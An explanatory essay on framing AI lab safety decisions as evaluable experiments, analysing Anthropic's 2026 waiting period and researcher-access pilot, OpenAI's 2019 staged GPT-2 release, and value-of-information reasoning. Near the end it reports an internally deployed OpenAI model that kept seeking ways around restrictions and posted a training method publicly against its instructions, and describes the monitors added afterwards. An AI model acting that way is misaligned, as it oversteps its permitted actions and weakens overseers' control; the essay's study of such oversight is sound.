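# Designing AI safety policies as experiments that can be evaluated

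## What it means to call a safety decision an experiment

AI companies must make safety decisions about their models before anyone knows how well those decisions will work, and they sometimes call such a decision an experiment. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage of text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing at scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) states, "This decision, as well as our discussion of it, is an experiment". In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it in research on more capable successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was adopting the wait "as an experiment". The mathematician Häggström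 (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and condemns it as hopelessly inadequate.

When a company calls a safety decision an experiment, people expect someone to learn something from it. Whether anyone does depends on how the company sets up the decision and what it meant by "experiment."

### What an AI company decides

A company that builds large AI models (a "lab") decides whether and when to train each one. Training begins with pretraining, a long run in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, and the lab can delay that run. Once the model exists, the lab decides whether its own staff may use it and for what, since a model that writes good software can also help build the next model. The lab also decides whether to release the model to everybody, restrict it to chosen customers, keep it in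 house, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and alter. Throughout this process, it chooses safeguards, such as filters against dangerous requests and security against theft. Several companies have put some of these decisions in writing as a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards.

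Anthropic made most of these choices at once in late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, in addition to the 14-day wait. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the release pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic could have called any of these steps an experiment, but outsiders would have learned little from the label alone, because people use the word for at least four different things.

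### Four meanings of the word

In the strict sense, an experiment is a test of a hypothesis. Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* defines it as research in which "variables are manipulated and their effects upon other variables observed". *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) opens with a dictionary entry that lists the controlled test and, as a separate, looser sense, "an innovative act". In that sense, any safety policy that nobody has tried before is an experiment.

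A pilot is a small first run that tests whether something can be done, not whether it has the intended effect. For example, a lab that lets a few outside teams study its data will find out whether the software and privacy checks work, but not whether outside scrutiny makes AI safer.

A demonstration is an action taken to show others that a practice is possible, or to signal commitment. Anthropic's strategy relies heavily on demonstrations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows "by example that responsible practices are possible", and competition for staff and customers then pushes its rivals to follow. He also describes the company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", referring to five principles he would like to see in legislation. One of them is speed limits on AI that improves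 itself, so the waiting period was both a demonstration and an experiment from the start.

Calling a safety decision an experiment can also be a hedge. The company admits beforehand that it may be wrong, which makes the decision easier to reverse and also easier to excuse. OpenAI hedged somewhat in this way when it wrote in its GPT-2 announcement, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Such an admission isn't dishonest, and a reversible decision is useful when there is little evidence. But a company can admit doubt without doing anything to reduce it, and may drop the policy six months later knowing no more than when it began.

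Governments mix these meanings too. *Policy piloting as policy learning* (Ettelt and Mays, 2014) examined three English health and social care programmes that ran between 2006 and 2011. The largest, a £60 million programme, tried to keep older people out of hospital through partnerships between health services and local authorities. Another gave people budgets to choose their own social care, and the third tested remote care through telehealth and telecare. Officials wanted to find out whether the policies worked, but they also wanted to start local change early, show other areas how to do it, and work out the practical details.

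These purposes conflict, as Ettelt and Mays (2013) report in *Policy experiments trade off between rigour and relevance*. For example, an official who wants to inspire other towns will pick a keen, well-run town to go first, but its results will be a poor guide to the average town. Even a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or places to a policy by lot, does not resolve this conflict. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *Policy experiments*, looked at trials of three prominent English policies and found that the trials were expected to confirm the policies.

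### A pilot that reported back

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot to test whether outside researchers could independently study how people use Claude without compromising users' privacy. The company published an account of the pilot that August, including the parts that went badly. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, had already recommended that AI companies pilot larger data-sharing programmes with researchers.

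Three groups took part: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. None of them saw any conversations. They wrote questions, such as what task a user was working on, and Claude answered them for each of roughly 250,000 conversations per group. Anthropic's software then sorted similar answers into clusters, dropped clusters with too few people, and produced descriptions and counts, which staff checked before passing them on. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) cautiously concludes that "so far the answer seems to be yes".

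On privacy, that verdict rests on something close to a real test, because Anthropic defined failure in advance and then had a competent outside team try to cause it. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the company wrote a threat model listing the disclosures it had to guard against, such as linking a named person to something they had discussed with Claude. It gave this list and the clusters to a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available, to identify somebody. The team could not. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, which fell outside the threat model, and Anthropic now plans to require many more users per cluster.

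The evidence on independence is thinner. The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the researchers free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, mostly those describing how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also removed the results for one question from the Oxford study because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. But Anthropic had chosen groups it already knew and trusted, and only the Stanford team had finished its write-up when the company reported. None of the early results seems likely to have tested the promise of independence much.

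The pilot also revealed problems that nobody could have settled by reasoning alone. The work was slow and expensive. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where casual and creative use is more common than among Claude's users. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data. It took much less time and money to find these problems with three teams than it would have with thirty.

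The pilot could not show whether this kind of access leads to better research than the alternatives, because no comparison group worked on similar questions using only public datasets. It excluded data from business customers and from developers who use Claude through its API. It also did not test whether outside research on usage makes anyone safer. Anthropic does not claim otherwise, and says its next step is to find out whether the programme can grow.

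### Campbell's trapped administrators

Anthropic could fairly easily admit that a research programme had been slow. Being candid is harder for a leader who has promised that a policy will work. Donald Campbell, a psychologist at Northwestern University, explained why in a classic paper, *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). He argued that modern nations should try out social programmes, measure the results, and keep or discard each programme accordingly. He thought governments did not do this, contrary to what many people believed, and that most programmes ended with no evaluation anyone could interpret.

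Campbell's explanation is that advocates win support for reforms by presenting them as certain to succeed. Social problems are hard, so most reforms achieve less than promised, and any clear measurement of the outcome then becomes a danger to the person who made the promise. That person is better off keeping the results ambiguous, avoiding a clean comparison and controlling what gets published. As Campbell put it, "There is safety under the cloak of ignorance." On his account, administrators who behave this way are reading their situation correctly, and they need not be stupid or corrupt to do so.

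So Campbell proposed that officials should stake their standing on the seriousness of the problem and treat any particular remedy as one of several. An official would announce Policy A as an experiment and say that, if five years brought no significant improvement, Policy B would follow. A bad result for Policy A would no longer threaten the official's job, because the job would be to keep at the problem until something worked. Campbell also wanted a moratorium on research that evaluates individual administrators rather than the policies open to them, since he expected people threatened in this way to sabotage the measurements.

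Campbell distinguishes experimental administrators, who justify a reform by the importance of the problem and so can accept that it failed, from trapped administrators, who have vouched for the reform itself and so cannot. He gives trapped administrators deadpan advice on how to get a favourable evaluation whether or not the reform works. They can start the programme in the very worst year, because the next will probably be closer to average, and collect testimonials from grateful participants. They can also compare people who completed a training course with those who dropped out, so that the course gets the credit for the determination of those who finished. An AI lab can use the first trick without meaning to. If it tightens its controls just after a record month of security incidents, it will probably see fewer the next month even if the controls do nothing.

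The head of an AI company doesn't face voters, but can face similar pressure from investors, recruits and regulators. Amodei has a stake in a particular policy, because he is asking legislators for mandatory waiting periods while his company tries out a short one, and a finding that the wait achieved nothing would undermine his proposal. But he has also committed himself to a problem, the pace of AI development, and has said that the number of days may grow, according to The Straits Times.

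Campbell's remedy fits AI imperfectly. Five years is a very long time in a field where companies replace their models within months. Moving on to Policy B also assumes that people can still try again after Policy A fails, which may not be true for the worst harms they fear from AI. His explanation of why officials prefer not to know does not seem to include that assumption.

### The six parts of an evaluable experiment

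A decision is an evaluable experiment if it has all six of the parts below.

| Part | What it is | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | A question that the company cannot yet answer, and whose answer would change what it does | Every result is compatible with the policy, so nobody learns anything from it. |
| Comparison | Evidence about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy | The policy gets the credit or the blame for changes that were coming anyway. |
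| Outcome measures | The quantities, fixed in advance, by which the company will judge the policy | The company can pick whichever number looks best afterwards. |
| Decision rule | A statement, made in advance, of which results lead to keeping, changing or ending the policy | The results come in and the policy carries on regardless. |
| Review date | The date by which the company reports results and decides the policy afresh | A temporary measure becomes permanent, or lapses without anyone noticing. |
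| Published report | An account by someone free to find against the policy | Failures stay inside the company. |

The comparison is the part of an experiment that people most often wrongly think they have. Campbell gives the example of a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. After traffic deaths in the state reached a record 324 in 1955, the governor brought in severe penalties. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. When Campbell and a colleague looked at a longer run of years, they found that deaths varied a good deal from year to year and that the fall in 1956 was barely larger than falls in several other years. Deaths had also fallen in comparable states nearby. They still concluded that the crackdown had done some good, because Connecticut kept improving faster than its neighbours for the next three years. They needed the comparison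 with those states to separate the real effect from the governor's inflated estimate.

Outcome measures can mislead even when an official picks them honestly. After Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because he had also reformed the record-keeping, while recorded homicides hardly changed. A lab that installs better monitoring should likewise expect a rise in recorded misuse that reflects the monitoring more than any change in users' behaviour.

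A review date is also different from a decision rule, though the two are easy to confuse. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay in pretraining if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This gives outsiders a date but no standard for how much progress would be enough, so Anthropic could either begin training or keep waiting in January without contradicting the statement.

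Campbell wanted the political opposition to be able to add its own indicators, so that the people in charge would not be the only ones choosing the evidence. He also wanted the basic records to be public and open to audit by both parties.

### Good decisions that are not experiments

A decision can lack most of these parts and still be right. A lab with strong reason to think a model is dangerous does not need a control group before withholding it, and there are some things nobody should test on the public just to see what happens.

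Demonstrations need separate treatment because their value depends mostly on how other people respond. Checkland (2021), in *Success in policy piloting*, starts from a framework that distinguishes programme success, where a policy achieves its goals, from political success, where it improves a government's reputation or advances its ideology. An AI company's demonstration can likewise succeed by influencing other companies. If rival labs adopt waiting periods because Anthropic did, its 14-day wait will have accomplished a good deal, even if nobody measures what happened during it. But their imitation wouldn't be evidence that waiting reduces risk, since a useless precaution can spread through an industry just as easily.

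## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and published enough along the way for outsiders to check how much anyone learned from the process. The company had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages and built it in four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and generally wrote the most coherent text.

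### From February to November

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 and a technical paper. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code, and announced no plan to release them. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

In May, OpenAI adopted a plan it called staged release. It would publish the models one at a time, from smallest to largest, and study the effects between releases. That month it published the second-smallest model and gave selected outside researchers access to the two largest. It published the third model in August, with a report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. It published the full model on 5 November, the same day as The Next Web's article *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*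 (2019).

The change in May was sensible, but it also changed the policy to be evaluated from withholding a model, which OpenAI was trying out in February, to pacing its release.

The original documents give two sets of sizes for the three smaller GPT-2 models. OpenAI first reported them as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected the counts to 124, 355 and 774 million. The models had not changed; OpenAI explained in the notes to its published code that the original counts "were wrong due to an error".

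### What OpenAI wrote down in advance

In February OpenAI named four misuses that worried it: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. Its stated aim was to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

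Apart from the six-month date, OpenAI made few commitments that others could check. It didn't explain how it would measure misuse, how much would be too much, or what it would compare that misuse with. It also didn't say what findings would lead it to release the full model early or withhold it permanently. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, on part of the difficulty. Clark wrote that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. OpenAI had listed possible misuses in February without estimating any of these.

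OpenAI gave reasons for releasing the second model in its May update, but only when it released the model. It considered how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help this took, how soon others would replicate the work, evidence of actual use, and demand from people with good uses for the model. These factors were reasonable, but OpenAI attached no weights or cut-offs to them, so even a reader who had seen the list in April could not have predicted whether OpenAI would release the model in May. OpenAI also promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" at the six-month mark. In August, Solaiman and colleagues reported that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and called on the field to develop frameworks for doing it.

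OpenAI came closest to setting a decision rule in August. It wrote that it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. OpenAI stated this condition in advance but didn't specify which findings or how much malicious use would matter, so it could decide in November what counted.

### How credible readers found the text

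OpenAI had four academic partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Cornell's work was the most relevant to the release decisions. For an initial study, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain used three sizes of GPT-2 to generate 20 continuations each of a real New York Times article. A person then picked the three or four most readable from each model, much as a propagandist would. According to Solaiman and colleagues, readers found the 355-million-parameter model's text credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article.

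OpenAI gave slightly different figures in its August announcement. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It released the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement.

Kreps and McCain's October study, which Solaiman and colleagues reprint, no longer used a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10. The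 average was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model.

OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, its announcement of the final model, that the small gain over the 774-million-parameter model made the company "more inclined to release". A survey of this size gives only weak support for that reasoning. The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, but the study had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If we plausibly assume that readers' scores typically varied by about two points, a survey with 200 readers per model would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of nearly 0.6 points. The gap in the survey was 0.19 points. Kreps and McCain presumed that the difference would become significant with more respondents.

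OpenAI also compared the full model with the 774-million-parameter model, which it had released in August. The significant increase in score, from 6.07 to 6.72, was between the 355-million and 774-million models, so it had come with that earlier release. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million model that was public in the spring. A company that releases models in a series can always compare the next one with the last, and may never ask whether the total increase is acceptable.

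### Propaganda, detectors and forums

Researchers at Middlebury tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on four collections of white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, and generated about 50 passages from each model. The passages mostly kept to the ideology of their sources. GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, was much less accurate on them than on ordinary GPT-2 text, although the sample was small.

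OpenAI released the full model even though a partner had found that a serious misuse was feasible. It may well have been right to, since a group with the necessary skills could already adapt the 774-million-parameter model. But OpenAI had set no threshold in August, so nobody can say whether a finding like this was supposed to change the plan.

OpenAI ran its own tests of whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Solaiman and colleagues report that a simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's text and 74% on the largest model's, compared with 50% for guessing. When they restricted the models to their likelier word choices, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November it had built one that caught about 95% of the full model's text.

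The difference is larger than it looks because people write most of the posts a detector would have to check. Suppose that machines write 1,000 of every 100,000 posts and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of both machine-written and human-written posts. It would flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human-written ones, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledged that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to work alone. But it had never made detection a condition of release, so falling short of its own estimate did not affect the release.

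OpenAI came closest to testing its original fear by monitoring for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues describe watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and talking to security experts and officials. They found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse on public forums. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

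Finding no misuse is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI also kept its monitoring methods secret because it feared the people it watched would go elsewhere, so outsiders could not judge how much misuse it would have caught. It conceded that state-backed groups were hard to observe. It also attributed the early discussion to press coverage of GPT-2, which means its own announcement had prompted some of the activity it was measuring. Until November, the people on these forums had only OpenAI's smaller models or other groups' copies to work with, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what they would do with the full model.

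### Copies of the model

Withholding a model prevents harm only if the people who would misuse it cannot get something equivalent elsewhere. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-sized version. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, published one later that month. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students had no previous experience with language models, adapted GROVER's code, and got results similar to OpenAI's on most tests of how well the model predicted text. They published the weights because they thought that many others could replicate the model too, and that large models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

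Replication was not always so easy. In June the programmer Connor Leahy had described his own attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. In a follow-up, *Addendum*, he admitted to "several rookie mistakes" in evaluating the result, and his model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. He had planned to publish the model but decided not to after talking with OpenAI and others, largely as a gesture of cooperation. For about six months, the cost and skill required, along with some goodwill, kept full-sized copies from the public.

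After August, a comparable model was freely available, so it became very hard to infer anything from OpenAI's decision to keep withholding the original. If misuse stayed low, withholding the original was probably preventing little. If misuse had risen, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model, the Brown model or a private copy. The months before August are easier to interpret, but there is no comparison for them because nobody released a similar model in full that February.

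By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI noted this but kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, withholding the model could do little to limit access to the capability, so the main reason left to finish the staged release was that it could show other labs how to do one.

### Precaution or publicity

OpenAI's best argument for caution was that it could not take a release back. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy there, called publishing the full models "irreversible", according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). OpenAI's policy director compared GPT-2 with face-swapping software, which people used to make pornography of others without their consent soon after its developers shared it openly. A lab that delays a release unnecessarily can still publish later, and a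 nine-month wait was a fairly small sacrifice for keeping that choice open.

As promised, OpenAI also returned to the subject after six months, explained its reasoning at length, and published partners' findings that were awkward for it. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, and the developers of GROVER adopted similar staged approaches. OpenAI began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations. The Partnership's research director, Peter Eckersley, told MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the staged release "was a useful experiment", because the debate had brought out many subtle problems in deciding when and how to publish. OpenAI was a member of the Partnership, so his view was not entirely independent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*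 (2023) notes that some people still recommended staged release four years later, though it had no standard time frame.

VentureBeat's *AI Weekly experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat* reported that critics, including François Chollet, who founded the deep learning library Keras, saw the staged release as a publicity stunt, and that researchers outside OpenAI could not fully verify its results without the model. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI itself found that detectors improved when it trained them on larger models' output. But in May OpenAI had published a large collection of text from all four models, which gave people building detectors much of what they needed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker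 Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but saw some value in the precedent.

The charge that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity is hard to settle, because a sincere precaution can attract as much attention as a stunt. A better criticism is that OpenAI set no test that its policy could fail, which anyone can check against what it published. If the smaller models had led to serious misuse, OpenAI would have had good reason to think its caution was justified. When no clear misuse appeared, it took this as a reason to release the next model. Neither outcome would have shown that withholding GPT-2 in February was a mistake.

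### What a reader could conclude in November 2019

Against the six parts of an evaluable experiment, the GPT-2 release does best on its review date and worst on its comparison.

| Part | What OpenAI had | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | An admission that the decision might be wrong and a list of feared misuses, but no question precise enough for a result to answer | Partial |
| Comparison | Surveys that compared model sizes, and nothing that compared withholding with release | Missing |
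| Outcome measures | Credibility, detection rates and observed misuse, none of which OpenAI had fixed as a measure in February | Partial |
| Decision rule | A statement in August that partners' findings or malicious use could change the plan, with no thresholds | Mostly missing |
| Review date | Six months, which OpenAI met | Present |
| Published report | A detailed account, written mainly by OpenAI's own staff, with studies by partners | Partial |

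The report is the hardest part to score. Under the standard agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarise, partners had to send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them and could not publish without its written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground. Middlebury's findings show that OpenAI did allow unwelcome results to be published. Still, partners who hoped for early access to the next model had a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access over unflattering results.

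The staged release was useful as a pilot. A reader in November 2019 could reasonably conclude that staged release was workable, that other labs would copy it, and that many people found GPT-2's news stories fairly credible. They could also conclude that detectors were not yet good enough to rely on and that no obvious wave of misuse had followed the smaller models. But nobody could tell from this evidence whether withholding the full model had prevented any harm, whether the fears behind the decision had been groundless, or whether the next lab with a stronger model should wait nine months or only a few days.

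## When a trial is worth running and when it is the wrong tool

A lab deciding whether to hold back its next model could try to learn more than OpenAI learned from GPT-2. But trials take time and money, and some put people at risk, so the lab should first work out how useful the answer would be.

### What an answer is worth

In statistics, the "value of information" is the expected benefit of learning something before making a decision. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, distinguish the value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the value of sample information, which is the expected benefit of a particular study. A study is worth running if its value exceeds its cost. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, attributes that value to the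 chance that new data will change which option looks best. If a company would keep its policy whatever a trial found, the trial is no use as a guide to that decision.

Suppose a company believes there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model to everyone would cause a loss of 100, in any unit that covers both money and harm. Restricting the model prevents that loss but gives up benefits worth 15, whether or not the model is dangerous. Unrestricted release has an expected loss of 20 (20% of 100), so the company should restrict the model.

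Suppose a trial could reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The company would then restrict the model only in the 20% of cases where restriction is necessary, so its expected cost would fall from 15 to 3, a gain of 12. If the chance of danger is 2%, the company should release the model, at an expected cost of 2. A perfect trial would cut this to 0.3, a gain of 1.7. A trial that costs 3 is therefore worth running when the chance of danger is 20% but not when it is 2%.

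Nobody knows the true probability that the model is dangerous, but the company may not need a precise figure. If the probability is p and p is below 15%, the company would release the model without a trial. A perfect trial then gains 85p, because the company pays 15 to restrict a dangerous model instead of losing 100 by releasing it. Above 15%, the company would restrict the model without a trial, so the trial gains 15(1 − p) by avoiding restrictions when the model is safe. A trial costing 3 is therefore worth running when p is between about 3.5% and 80%, and is worth most at 15%, where the company has no reason to prefer releasing or restricting. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a similar pattern in an economic model where firms should adopt a new technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it below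 a lower one, and gather information in between.

Real trials make mistakes, which reduce their value and can eliminate it. Suppose a trial detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe one 10% of the time. At a 20% chance of danger, it gains 7.4, compared with 12 for a trial that makes no mistakes. If it detects only 30% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 16%. That is still above the 15% level at which the company would restrict the model, so it would restrict the model whatever the trial found, and the trial would gain nothing.

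### When the trial does some of the harm

So far we have assumed that the trial is instant and harmless. In practice, a company must either keep the model restricted while it investigates or let some people use it and watch what happens.

Health services face this choice with new drugs. NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, appraised new cancer drugs 229 times between 2011 and 2022. In 69% of those appraisals, Vervaart reports, fewer than half of the trial participants had died, so estimates of long-term survival relied heavily on extrapolation. A health service can approve such a drug while research continues, and risk giving patients something inferior. Or it can restrict the drug to research until more data arrive, but some patients may then miss a treatment that would have helped them.

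Both options change the results of the example. Suppose the 15 is the loss from restricting the model for a year, and the company keeps it restricted during a two-month trial. The company then loses 2.5 even if the model turns out to be safe. If the company instead gives some people access, a dangerous model might do a tenth of the full damage before the company stops it.

| Trial | Gain if the chance of danger is 20% | Gain if the chance of danger is 2% |
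|---|---|---|
| Perfect, instant and harmless | 12 | 1.7 |
| Detects 80% of dangerous models, with 10% false alarms | 7.4 | 0 |
| Perfect, with the model restricted for two months | 10 | −0.75 |
| Perfect, but does a tenth of the damage | 10 | 1.5 |
| Perfect, but does all the damage | −5 | 0 |

These gains do not include the trial's own cost of 3. If the chance of danger is 2%, restricting the model for two months to study it is worse than releasing it, even if the study costs nothing. If the chance is 20%, a trial that exposes people is worth running as long as it does less than 45% of the damage a full release would do.

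How much a small trial limits damage depends on the kind of harm. Fraud grows roughly with the number of users, so a trial with a tenth of them should do about a tenth of the damage. If a single user could set off a catastrophe, a smaller trial makes it less likely that this user is among the participants, but doesn't make the catastrophe any smaller.

### Taking a release back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off users, remove a feature or return to an older version, so it can stop a trial before it does much damage if its monitoring works. It cannot stop a trial of published weights, because users run their own copies and the company has no way to recall them. It therefore makes sense for the company to learn what it can from server access before publishing the weights. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that anyone sharing weights should consider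 how a malicious party could modify the model, including by training it further.

Withdrawing access doesn't undo what a model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, while limited to internal use, posted a new training method on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but competitors in a public speed contest for training small models had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The method was harmless, but instructions for a weapon could have spread the same way.

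A technology also becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know its social effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology may be too entrenched to change.

According to the health economics paper *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, data that arrive after a treatment is approved are worth less than data that arrive before, if reversing the approval is costly. McKenna, Soares and colleagues, in *Unifying Research and Reimbursement Decisions*, conclude that restricting a treatment to research ("only in research") may be right even if it looks cost-effective, when approval would commit large costs that nobody could recover.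 *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a proposal on evaluating robotic surgery, calls early adoption a "research killer", because once a technology is in use, the financial interest in further evidence fades and randomizing patients becomes harder to justify. A company that plans to release an AI model first and study it later should expect similar difficulties, especially once customers have built products on the model.

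### Where one error is too many

Trial and error works only if someone can learn from the error and try again. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, rejects it for threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argues that such threats call for foresight and a willingness to accept the downsides of preventive action before anything has gone wrong.

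A similar problem arises with losses well short of extinction. If the loss in the example rises from 100 to 100,000 and the chance of danger falls to 1%, release has an expected loss of 1,000, so the company should clearly restrict the model. Even a perfect trial can still gain no more than 15, because it can only spare the company an unnecessary restriction. If a dangerous model would do even a fiftieth of the damage during the trial, the trial's expected harm is 20, which is more than it could gain. The benefit of a trial can't exceed the loss from the restriction, but its harm has no similar limit.

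A good record can mislead when failures are rare and severe. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the disaster on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, since a vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of failure on each flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time.

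Trying to predict dangers in advance also has problems. Bostrom ranked the sudden routes to extinction roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. Van de Poel uses another nanotechnology scenario, in which runaway robots consume the planet, to show how thrilling but unlikely dangers can distract people from more important ones. He also cites Aaron Wildavsky's argument that efforts to prevent predicted risks often weaken society's ability to cope with surprises.

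These are good reasons to doubt any particular forecast, but they don't make it safer to run a trial that could end in catastrophe. A company can test some of its safeguards without risking the full harm. For example, it can hire a team to try to steal a dummy file, or check whether a filter blocks requests about a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance. These trials rely on proxy outcomes, so they answer a narrower question than whether the safeguards would prevent the real harm.

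### OpenAI's case for learning from release

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, a policy in which a company releases models in steps, learns from how people use them and applies the lessons to the next model. Some of the claims behind this argument are better supported than others.

OpenAI once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, which would let people learn how to make the next one safe by studying the current one. But a steady rise in usefulness can still bring abrupt changes in behaviour. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, while the long-running model it described in 2026 often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier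 models are "useful but not definitive for future systems".

OpenAI also claims that real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, and its long-running model provides good evidence for this. While staff used the model under monitoring, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not caught, and it paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and then restored limited access. This supports a small, closely monitored deployment within the company, which is very different from a public release. It is also unclear how much real use contributed to finding the problems, because the unauthorised post happened during an internal evaluation, and more varied testing might have found some of the others.

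OpenAI's check on the new safeguards was also limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. But it had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay provides little evidence about whether they would catch a new kind of failure.

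The policy also depends on mistakes staying small enough to correct. That assumption is reasonable when a model runs on monitored servers and its failures are visible and limited, but much less so for published weights or for harm that nobody notices until later. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky to release despite their benefits. It says it might then test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. It refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework, for the hard trade-offs.

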